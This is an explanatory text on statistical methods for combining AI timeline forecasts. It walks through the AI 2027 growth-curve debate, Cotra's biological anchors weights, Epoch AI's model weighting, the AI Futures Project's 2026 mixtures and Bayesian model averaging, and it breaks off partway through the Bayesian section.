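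In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the model. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), one of the main objections was that the superexponential curve had too much weight. Another was that the curve makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, even if it starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This happens because the successive doubling times add up to 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 4.5 / 0.1, which is 45 months.

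The same property explains the narrow range in the top row of the table. The simulation samples the required horizon over a very wide range, but the fixed 10 per cent decay cancels most of the effect. Raising the horizon from one month to 1,200 years adds 62 months to the wait under exponential growth and only 13 under superexponential growth. The forecasts from almost half of the runs were therefore much less uncertain than the list of sampled inputs suggests.

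The response rejected the objection about the weight and argued that the weight should have been higher than 45 per cent. An AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Skills such as planning and correcting mistakes also carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier. The first argument depends on measuring a task by how long it takes a human, since on a measure of intrinsic difficulty there may always be tasks too hard for any AI. It also doesn't show that the curve bends early enough to affect the forecast. Lifland relied on a judgment that the bend would come before the horizon got close to infinity, and agreed that the recent acceleration in METR's data was not strong evidence for such a bend.

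The reply about the 15 nanoseconds was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because a less capable AI is at an earlier, slower stage of a superexponential curve. That is a reasonable defence of the curve. It also means the two inputs are not independent, so a simulation that varied both would have to draw them jointly.

Some of titotal's objections did change the dates. A coding error made the model's AI-driven speed-up of research grow too quickly. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research ran at 3.06 times its normal pace instead of the 1.87 times Lifland had intended. Fixing this error alone moved the median nine months later. The fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some smaller improvements together moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder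 by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

The coding error affected every run, whichever growth curve the run used. So did the failure to allow properly for diminishing returns to research. Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix of May 2025 attributes a delay of 13 months, the largest in the update, to correcting this failure. Letting the chance of superexponential growth rise with the time horizon added five months, and putting a distribution on the 10 per cent decay added one. The growth curve mattered, but much of the revision came from assumptions common to all three curves.

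The AI Futures Project has since handled the growth curve in two other ways. Its December 2025 model treats the rate at which doublings get easier as a continuous parameter, d. Each doubling needs d times as much progress as the one before, so d = 1 gives exponential growth and smaller values give superexponential growth. Gelman recommends this kind of expansion. At d = 0.95, the 10-year horizon in the table would take 51 months to reach, compared with 37 months at d = 0.9 and 73 at d = 1. The median value of d in the new model was 0.92.

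The choice of growth curve still mattered a great deal. The AI Futures Project reports that pure exponential growth, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, would have moved his forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen in recent data, about four months, exponential growth gave a date of 2030. Kokotajlo was not sure that the other inputs should stay unchanged, because changing the growth curve also changes what a given time horizon means, and perhaps how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

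In August 2026 the group added two more methods for estimating when the automated coder would arrive, partly because people disagreed strongly about the growth curve. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland and colleagues expected uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but thought this mattered far less than it did for time horizons. They combined the three methods in an explicit mixture.

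Kokotajlo noticed that all three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a weak reason, because each method only calibrates one part of the same model. All three use the same projections of computing power and research labour, which were eight months old by then. If those projections are wrong, all three dates are wrong in the same direction and could still agree.

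### Sampled, mixed or fixed

To check how much uncertainty a forecast includes, list everything the date depends on and sort the list into what the simulation sampled, what it mixed and what it fixed. For Lifland's version of the April 2025 time-horizon model, the list looks like this:

| Treatment | What it applied to |
|---|---|
| Sampled | Required time horizon; current doubling time; extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough; lead of companies' internal models over public ones |
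| Mixed | Shape of the growth curve, with weights of 45, 45 and 10 per cent |
| Fixed | Starting horizon of 15 minutes; 10 per cent change per doubling; formula for AI's speed-up of research; METR's tasks as the measure of progress; no catastrophe, government slowdown or serious supply disruption |

When a forecast uses sampled inputs, a reader can check whether the inputs were drawn jointly and whether their distributions were wide enough to include values that would surprise the modeller. When a forecast is a mixture, a reader can look for the weights, which may be hidden among the parameters, and see how far the predicted date moves when they change.

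It is reasonable to fix some inputs. A forecaster may assume that no government will slow AI down, as long as everyone who uses the forecast knows it depends on that assumption. The response also argued that sampling the starting horizon would have made little difference, which is a good reason to leave it fixed. Rerunning the model with another plausible value would test this claim. If the forecast date moves by years, as it did with algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, the input needs a distribution in every component that uses it.

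## The biological anchors mixture, step by step

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is short for transformative AI) is the standard example of an AI forecast that mixes rival hypotheses with weights chosen by judgment. Cotra released the draft in 2020, the same year as the language model GPT-3, and warned that many of the estimates were still changing.

Cotra asked when some project would be able to afford the computation to train a *transformative model*, a single AI system that would make the economy grow about ten times faster if copies of it worked throughout the economy. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she described this date as a useful proxy for the arrival of transformative AI because it is concrete enough to estimate.

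### The six anchors

The unit of computation is the *FLOP*, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as a guide to estimate the number in six different ways.

| Component | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
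| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's own text. At least one later summary gives the short horizon a weight of 15 per cent and a median of about 10³², gives the long horizon 20 per cent and about 10³⁷, and puts the genome anchor at 10³³.

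The three horizon anchors share a calculation. The brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and if each firing is worth about one FLOP the brain runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training it is then

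training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the model's FLOP per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, P is the number of parameters and K is a constant estimated from past training runs. K × P^0.8 is the number of examples the model has to learn from, and each example lasts H seconds. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, boils this down to about 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. The medium horizon's median is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, which gives the 3 × 10³⁴ in the table.

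The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes. Cotra gave it a weight of 20 per cent, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training. A model trained at this horizon might learn customer service, for example, since a good reply usually depends on the last few things the caller said.

Cotra called the long horizon, from about 12 days to 32 years, the "naive default". She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take experience of that length to tell which of two models learns better. She gave the largest weight to the medium horizon, which lies between the other two. Human feedback, or splitting long tasks into short ones, could plausibly shorten a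 horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but getting it down to seconds seemed harder.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed and a horizon of years but cuts the parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so the anchor implies that a mouse-like model able to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train. Nobody had trained one. She still gave the anchor a weight of 10 per cent, because the genome might indicate how much of the training needs a long horizon.

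For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by the billion seconds in the first 32 years of life. She then multiplied the result by 1,000, mainly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent because it implies that rich companies had overlooked a very cheap way to build transformative AI.

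The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm, which gave an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds. She expected engineers to need less computation than this. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about as much computation as those ancestors performed in a fraction of a second.

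### How the weights were set

Each anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation is distributed roughly as the anchor predicts. Only one anchor can describe the smallest amount, so the anchors are rival hypotheses, as was argued in the replies to Roodman.

Cotra set two of the six weights by subtraction. She gave the four anchors that require the least compute 5, 20, 10 and 30 per cent, a total of 65. She put 80 per cent on the long horizon anchor's compute or less being enough, which left 15 for that anchor, and 90 per cent on the evolution anchor's compute or less being enough, which left 10 for evolution. She could see how someone might lower the 80 per cent to about a third, so she thought very different weights were reasonable.

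One piece of evidence did affect the weights, namely that no company had yet built transformative AI. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computation or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP and some of the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lifetime anchor lost about 30 per cent of its probability, the short horizon about 10 per cent, and the others less than 5 per cent each.

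Cotra then rescaled each distribution to sum to one and took the losses into account informally when choosing the weights. A strict update would multiply the lifetime anchor's weight by 0.7 and then rescale all the weights, so a weight of 5 per cent after the update corresponds to about 7 per cent before it. Cotra described the evidence as almost a factor of two against the anchor, which is somewhat more than a 30 per cent loss justifies.

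In the finished mixture, the components with lower compute estimates than the medium horizon have a combined weight of 35 per cent, and so do those with higher ones. The mixture's median is therefore close to the medium horizon's median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra told Filan that people had tended to expect AI either any day now or in something like 70 years. The middle anchors gave them a reason to put probability in between.

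### From computation to dates

Suppose that Cₖ(t) is the computation needed in year t if anchor k is right, and B(t) is the most that any project can afford. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year t is

F(t) = Σ wₖ P(Cₖ(t) ≤ B(t))

Better algorithms lower Cₖ over time. Cotra assumed that most requirements halve every two to three years, up to a limit on total improvement that depends on the anchor. The lifetime anchor's requirement halves more slowly, every three and a half years, and falls by at most a factor of 100, presumably because a method as efficient as a child's learning leaves less to improve.

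B(t) is a budget multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. The largest budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest national economy, which would grow by 3 per cent a year.

Cotra used a single value of B for each year. Because B is the same for every anchor, mixing the requirements and then finding the dates gives the same result as finding each anchor's dates and then mixing them.

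The next table follows the medium horizon's median requirement, which halves every 2.5 years from 2020. The other trends run at Cotra's starting rates until the budget reaches its ceiling. The ceiling is based on an assumed US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
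| 2035 | 4.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the training run requires about 19 million times what anyone can afford, but by 2045 it is affordable. Cotra's full model reaches that point later, partly because its trends flatten gradually as they approach their ceilings.

At the same rates, a tenfold increase in the computation required delays the date by about two and a half years while the budget is still doubling every two years, and by about four years after the budget reaches its ceiling. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, which delays the date by only a few decades. *Biological Anchors* calls it suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 despite these differences in computation. Much of that closeness comes from the anchors'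 shared assumption of exponential growth.

The full model gave probabilities of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra rounded its median of 2052 to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that the model's results, including about 15 per cent by 2036, had been close to her overall view at the time.

### What the 10 per cent remainder covers

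The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that training would take more computation than even the evolution anchor predicts. Cotra had no way to estimate how much more, so she assumed that in this case transformative AI would not arrive before 2100. Her graph shows this 10 per cent as a hump far to the right, but the hump's position does not affect the dates.

The 10 per cent remainder multiplies every probability from the anchors by 0.9. Without it, the forecast would be 52 per cent by 2050 and 87 per cent by 2100. Cotra thought a remainder of 25 per cent would also be defensible, but not one of 50 per cent or more. With a remainder of 25 per cent, and the other weights reduced in proportion, the forecast would be 39 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

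The remainder can only make the forecast later, and the mixture has no matching component for AI that arrives by an easier route. Cotra told Filan that a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, might transform the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it. Karnofsky added in *Forecasting transformative AI* that AI too weak to be transformative might earn enough money, or help researchers enough, to bring forward the training of a transformative model.

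The omission is less serious than it looks, because Cotra read the anchors broadly. Any training run whose compute falls within an anchor's range counts in favour of that anchor, whatever method it uses. But she set the weights of the low-compute anchors mostly by asking whether particular methods would work, and the framework does not cover a transformation that involves no single large training run.

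Suppose an analyst multiplied all of Cotra's probabilities by 0.9 and assigned the remaining 10 percentage points to unmodelled routes, with 5 points for arrival by 2030 and 5 for arrival between 2030 and 2050. The probability by 2030 would rise from 8 to 12 per cent, and the probability by 2050 from 47 to 52 per cent. The probabilities for early dates change most in relative terms, and they matter most to anyone deciding what to do soon.

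Even for late arrival, the remainder covers only one cause, a compute requirement above the anchors' range. If 10³¹ FLOP were enough but nobody could assemble the right data or training environments, AI would be late even though that requirement is well within the range. The remainder also doesn't account for errors in the trends for algorithms, prices and spending, such as Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress.

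Cotra dealt with such problems by judgment. She thought the model gave too much probability to the next few years, when data or regulation might hold AI back, and too little to dates fifty years away, because somebody would probably have found a different route by then. She guessed that these errors roughly cancelled at the median. She also told Filan that the uncertainty outside the model was probably smaller than the uncertainty inside it, where the estimates of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. That comparison is hard to support, since a wide range inside a model is weak evidence of how much the model has left out.

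### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to when people will build an AI of human ability. He expected the first such AI to come from a method that nobody could yet describe, unless it came very soon. Cotra's quantities, such as the number of parameters and of training examples, might not apply to that method.

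*Biological Anchors* illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so the scientist measures it and extrapolates the growth in ship size to estimate when a ship will be as big.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the 2050 median in Cotra's 2020 report because it fit a half-serious rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts did not fit the rule very closely and that people who used the same report had reached quite different dates. His own median was about 40 years away, and some others had medians of 15 years or less. This range is a fair defence against the charge that the method always produces the same number, but it also shows how much the result depends on the user's judgment.

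Karnofsky's main reply, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), was that the report puts bounds on the date and does not pinpoint it. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra costed, and that computation was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

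But if brute force would work, the date at which it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, because researchers will use anything cheaper that they find first. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, even very large training runs would be affordable, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore gave these probabilities, with the range of views he could sympathise with:

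| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Yudkowsky had already considered the idea of an upper limit, which works only if the method whose cost is being estimated can produce human-level intelligence at all. He thought it probably could not. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a similar design was a strong contender for reaching human-level intelligence. Language models have since gone well beyond the level Yudkowsky named, which favours Karnofsky on this point, although developers have also changed the training methods a good deal.

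If the anchors are upper limits, each component gives the latest likely date under its hypothesis. The mixture's cumulative probabilities are then minimums, so 47 per cent by 2050 means at least 47 per cent. Cotra instead treated the output as a central estimate, reasoning that missing data and other obstacles could delay the date by about as much as more efficient methods could bring it forward.

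An upper limit on cost can't rule out AI arriving early, so the 50 per cent cap on the probability of AI by 2036 in Karnofsky's table needs other support. Karnofsky largely accepted this. He wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that the report contained no positive argument that should change the minds of people who expected AI soon for other reasons. His case against early dates rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them, and on his view that anyone predicting such a large change bears the burden of proof.

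## Subjective weights on whole models and methods

Cotra's weights had a definite meaning because they applied to rival hypotheses inside one model. Forecasters also put weights on whole models, built by different people on different principles. These models are all simplifications, and several can be partly right at once, so it is less clear what a weight of 0.5 on one of them means.

### What a judgment weight can mean

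A weight can be the probability that the model is essentially right. This meaning best fits the derivation of the mixture formula. No simplified model is exactly right, so the weight depends heavily on how much error "essentially" allows. For example, Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low, so her model would be wrong if judged by its dates but might still be right if judged by its structure.

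An analyst can also use weights to rate how trustworthy the models are, by comparing their data and reasoning. These ratings need not be probabilities. Or the weights can express expected predictive value, if the analyst chooses the ones that should make the mixture predict best. A model that is almost certainly wrong can then get a large weight because it offsets the faults of the others.

Two models in Epoch AI's review show how much these meanings can differ. The biological anchors model gave a 47 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2050, and Tom Davidson's *semi-informative priors* model gave 11 per cent. Davidson's model ignores how AI works and treats each year of research so far (or each unit of some other input) as a failed trial. The simplest rule of this kind is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial after n failures at 1/(n + 2).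 This gives a 50 per cent chance in the first year, so Davidson used generalisations of the rule that start from a more plausible figure.

Suppose an analyst thinks the biological model has a 20 per cent chance of being essentially right and Davidson's model has a 5 per cent chance. That leaves a 75 per cent chance that neither is, and in that case the analyst would put the probability of arrival by 2050 at 20 per cent. The analyst also rates the biological model 6 out of 10 for trustworthiness and Davidson's 4 out of 10.

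| Meaning of the weight | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being right, with 0.75 on "neither" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% |
| The same, rescaled to leave out "neither" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Relative trustworthiness | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Expected predictive value | 0.39 | 0.61 | 25% |

The last row follows because the log score is proper. The analyst's own probability is 25 per cent, so the analyst expects a forecast of 25 per cent to score best. Combining the two models gives that forecast when the biological model has a weight of 0.39. This weight depends on the question. For arrival by 2100, the models gave 78 and 20 per cent. If the analyst's probability is 60 per cent when neither model is right, the analyst's overall probability is 62 per cent, and the biological model needs a weight of 0.72 for the combined forecast to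 match it.

Rescaling distorts the forecast most here. It turns a 20 per cent chance of being right into a weight of 0.80 and raises the forecast by 15 points without any new evidence about AI.

### Epoch AI's weights in January 2023

Epoch AI used two of these meanings at once. It asked its staff how likely they thought each model's assumptions and methodology were to be "essentially accurate", but warned readers not to take the answers too literally as probabilities and described them as a rough guide to the models' relative trustworthiness.

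Eight people answered. Epoch AI rescaled each person's weights to sum to one and averaged them across the team. The rescaling removed information about how much each person trusted the list as a whole. Someone who gave one model a 40 per cent chance and the other four a combined 10 per cent would end up with the same weight of 0.80 on the favourite as someone who gave 4 per cent and a combined 1 per cent.

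| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight | Range of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |
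| Published combination | 8% | 27% | 54% | | |

The combined forecast had a median of 2089 and a 90 per cent quantile of 3022. All eight people gave most of their weight to the biological and semi-informative models combined. They differed mainly in how they valued *inside-view* models, which use details such as the price of computation, against *outside-view* models, which rely on broad historical rates.

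The published combination differs slightly from the weighted average of the rows above it, which is 6, 29 and 51 per cent. The published 8 per cent could be a weighted average of 8, 6, 3, 4 and 1 per cent only if the biological model had all the weight. Epoch AI had only a few points on each model's curve, so it fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail of late dates, to each model and averaged the fitted curves. The fitting presumably explains the difference, and Epoch AI cautioned that it involved a good deal of judgment.

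"Essentially accurate" is also ambiguous because the models forecast somewhat different events. A person could fully trust the brain emulation model on brain emulation and still give it little weight as a forecast of transformative AI, which might come sooner by another route. Epoch AI suggested that the model might serve as an upper bound on the date if methods such as machine learning fail or progress very slowly. A model of an alternative route should be combined with the others by taking the earlier of the two dates, but averaging treats it as a rival hypothesis. The model's low weight limits the harm, since brain emulation contributes less than 3 of the 51 points by 2100 in the direct average. The problem matters more for the phase transitions model, which can be used to date AI only with a further estimate of how likely AI is to cause the economic shift or follow soon after it.

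Epoch AI kept people's overall forecasts out of this mixture and combined five of them separately. It asked staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, and took a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. It reasoned that each model starts from its own assumptions, whereas each forecaster has already taken everything into account. The largest weight, 0.40, went to Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests. This combination gave probabilities of 25 per cent by 2030, 57 per cent by 2050 and 88 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2045.

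The two medians are 44 years apart. Epoch AI inferred that the forecasters were using a lot of information or reasoning that none of the models contained. If so, there was a substantial chance that all five models were missing something important, and the model-based mixture gave that possibility no weight.

### The August 2026 mixture

The AI Futures Project applied weights within a single model, to three ways of setting one of its inputs. The input is the effective compute that an automated coder requires, and the model dates the automated coder by calculating when AI will reach that level. Until August 2026 the group set the level from METR's time horizon alone. On that basis, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

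Anchoring on the time horizon means extrapolating it until it reaches the length of task that an automated coder could handle. Nobody knows that length. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years of human work to one because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Anchoring on coding uplift means extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows exponentially in the simplest version is the uplift minus 1. If U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ the uplift at which the automated coder arrives and D the doubling time, then

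wait = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the excess of uplift over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

Even today's uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4, which may well be an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2, and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

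The full model uses the same evidence less directly. One part of it calculates how much coding a mixture of people and AI agents can do at each level of capability. Once this part is adjusted to reproduce both today's uplift and the rate at which uplift is growing, it gives the capability at which AI alone could do all the coding.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue grows exponentially with capability. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The authors extrapolated this trend and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold as their median for current growth. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and how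 much computation a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the update objected that revenue could keep rising through wider adoption or generous financing even if capability stood still.

Each author chose weights for the methods based on uplift, the time horizon and revenue, and uplift got the most. They favoured it because they had a clearer idea of what uplift an automated coder would provide than of its time horizon or its maker's revenue, and because they expected uplift to follow an exponential more closely than the time horizon. The time horizon, however, was easier to measure than uplift and tracked coding ability more directly than revenue did. Kokotajlo put about half his weight on uplift (a reader of the update quoted the AI Futures Project's website as showing 49.9 per cent). That component had a 10 per cent quantile of November 2026, a median of October 2027 and a 90 per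 cent quantile of May 2031.

The software ran the model separately under each method and combined the results as a weighted mixture. These weights are hard to read as probabilities that a method is right, because all three methods could be right at once. When an automated coder arrives, it will have some time horizon, provide some uplift and earn some revenue. The methods are more like three measurements of one quantity, the effective compute required, and the stated reasons for the weights concern the quality of those measurements. But the measurements share most of a model, so mixing their distributions is safer than multiplying them.

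Anyone who sets weights and inputs by judgment may also unintentionally choose ones that give a familiar answer. The authors acknowledged this risk for their parameter estimates and tried not to look at the results while choosing the estimates, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

### Adjusting the mixture by hand

None of the authors simply adopted the mixture as their forecast. Lifland and colleagues published three separate forecasts, each with its author's own adjustments.

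| Author | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Adjustment after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Slightly narrower and one month earlier |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Later, with a longer tail |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Later |

Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast because the three methods agreed. He also moved it a month earlier because of a fourth method, which compared real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Events had moved at about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, which implied that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

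Lifland had made a similar allowance for unknown mistakes in the *AI 2027* model, choosing a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model's was December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He adjusted the new model's forecast by less because the group had tested that model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of suitable training data might delay progress more than it did in the new model.

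Brendan Halstead found the model too confident. It gave a 70 per cent probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, and Halstead reduced these to 60 and 80 per cent. Adding a component for "all of these methods are wrong" could have produced the same numbers. If that component has weight ε and gives a probability of G(t) by date t, the adjusted forecast is

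F_adjusted(t) = (1 − ε) F(t) + ε G(t)

Taking the model's 2035 figure as 90 per cent, several choices of ε and G match Halstead's adjustment:

| Weight on "all wrong" | Its probability by 2030 | Its probability by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

These rows represent different opinions. In the top row, the model is probably sound, but if it fails, the automated coder is a long way off. In the bottom row, the model is as likely as not to be wrong, but its failure would delay the automated coder only moderately. Halstead's two reduced figures are consistent with both opinions. An explicit component for the model's failure would make the forecaster choose between them, and other people could then debate the chance of failure and its consequences separately.

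An explicit weight can also change as evidence comes in. In the middle row, if January 2030 arrives without an automated coder, the weight on "all wrong" rises from 20 to 40 per cent, because the probability of this outcome was 30 per cent under the methods and 80 per cent under the "all wrong" component. The adjusted forecast, taken as a single curve, implies the same 50 per cent probability of arrival by 2035 as the reweighted mixture, but it doesn't show how far to trust the model afterwards.

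Halstead also needed dates for a later milestone, AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He reweighted the simulation runs until their dates for the automated coder matched his own distribution. The share of runs that reached the automated coder before 2030 had to fall from about 70 per cent to 60, so each of those runs got a weight of about 0.86. The share that reached it after 2035 had to rise from about 10 per cent to 20, so each of those got a weight of about 2. This method keeps the model's connection between the two milestones, but it can only make existing runs more or less common, so it can't show what would happen after a delay whose cause the model leaves out.

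Halstead did use explicit components for the time between the two milestones. Each run had a 25 per cent chance of being given a minimum of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that the model left out. Each run also drew a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. A critic can dispute the 25 per cent or the six months without rejecting the rest.

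The shape of an "all wrong" component also depends on which way the models might be wrong. Lifland and Halstead both expected unknown errors to make the automated coder arrive later. But a model can also miss something that speeds up progress. In November the authors moved their forecasts earlier after Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already accelerating research more than was likely under the model. A broad component with some probability on very early dates would have allowed for errors in both directions.

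### Several versions of one model

An analyst who distrusts subjective weights may give every model the same weight. Somebody still has to judge what counts as a separate model, and, as with the edited copy of model A, the approach with the most versions gets the most weight. With equal weights, Epoch AI's five models give a 20 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2050. If three people published lightly edited copies of the biological model, the equal average would rise to 30 per cent.

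Real duplicates are usually less exact. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Both represent AI taking over AI research, so they could easily share mistakes about that process. An analyst who treated the three August methods and METR's model as four equally weighted models would give the AI Futures Model three quarters of the weight. The November update has a similar overlap, because one method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and another is the full model restricted to runs that match METR's recent estimates.

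The simplest remedy is to weight families of models first and then divide each family's weight among its members. With Epoch AI's models, one might give half the weight to the inside view, split equally between biological anchors and brain emulation, and half to the outside view, split equally among the other three. The probability by 2100 is then 51 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under equal weights. Copies of the biological model would share its quarter of the total weight, so adding them would not change the probability. Statisticians call prior weights that work this way *dilution priors*.

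Families have sharp boundaries, whereas similarity is a matter of degree. Climate scientists, whose models often share computer code, sometimes use a sliding scale. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of models i and j, from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones, each model's weight is proportional to

1 / (1 + Σ Sᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other models. If A and its copy have a similarity of 0.8 and neither resembles B, the weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The probability of arrival by 2040 is then 56 per cent, much closer to the 54 per cent without the copy than to the 69 per cent under equal weights.

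The analyst still has to decide how similar two models are. It is better to do this by comparing their data, equations and assumptions, and asking which mistakes would spoil both forecasts, than by comparing the forecasts themselves. METR pointed out that changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Judged by their forecasts, two copies of the model that differed only in this parameter would look unrelated, while two models that reached the same date from separate evidence would be penalized as duplicates, even though their agreement ought to count. A useful check on any weighting scheme is to add an exact copy of one model and see whether the combined forecast changes.

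A second version of a model may still justify more weight on the whole family if another team wrote its own code and got the same dates, because a programming error is then less likely. The extra weight should depend on how likely such an error was to begin with, and it will usually be far less than the weight of a new model.

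## Bayesian model averaging and what its weights mean

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) starts from weights chosen by judgment and updates them with data. The combined forecast is an ordinary mixture, and BMA differs from other methods only in its weights. Each weight is the probability, given the data, that its model is the true one.

### From Bayes' theorem to weights

Write P(Mₖ) for the probability of model k before the data, and p(y | Mₖ) for the probability that the model gave to the data y. Bayes' theorem then gives the weight

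P(Mₖ | y) = P(Mₖ) p(y | Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(Mⱼ) p(y | Mⱼ)

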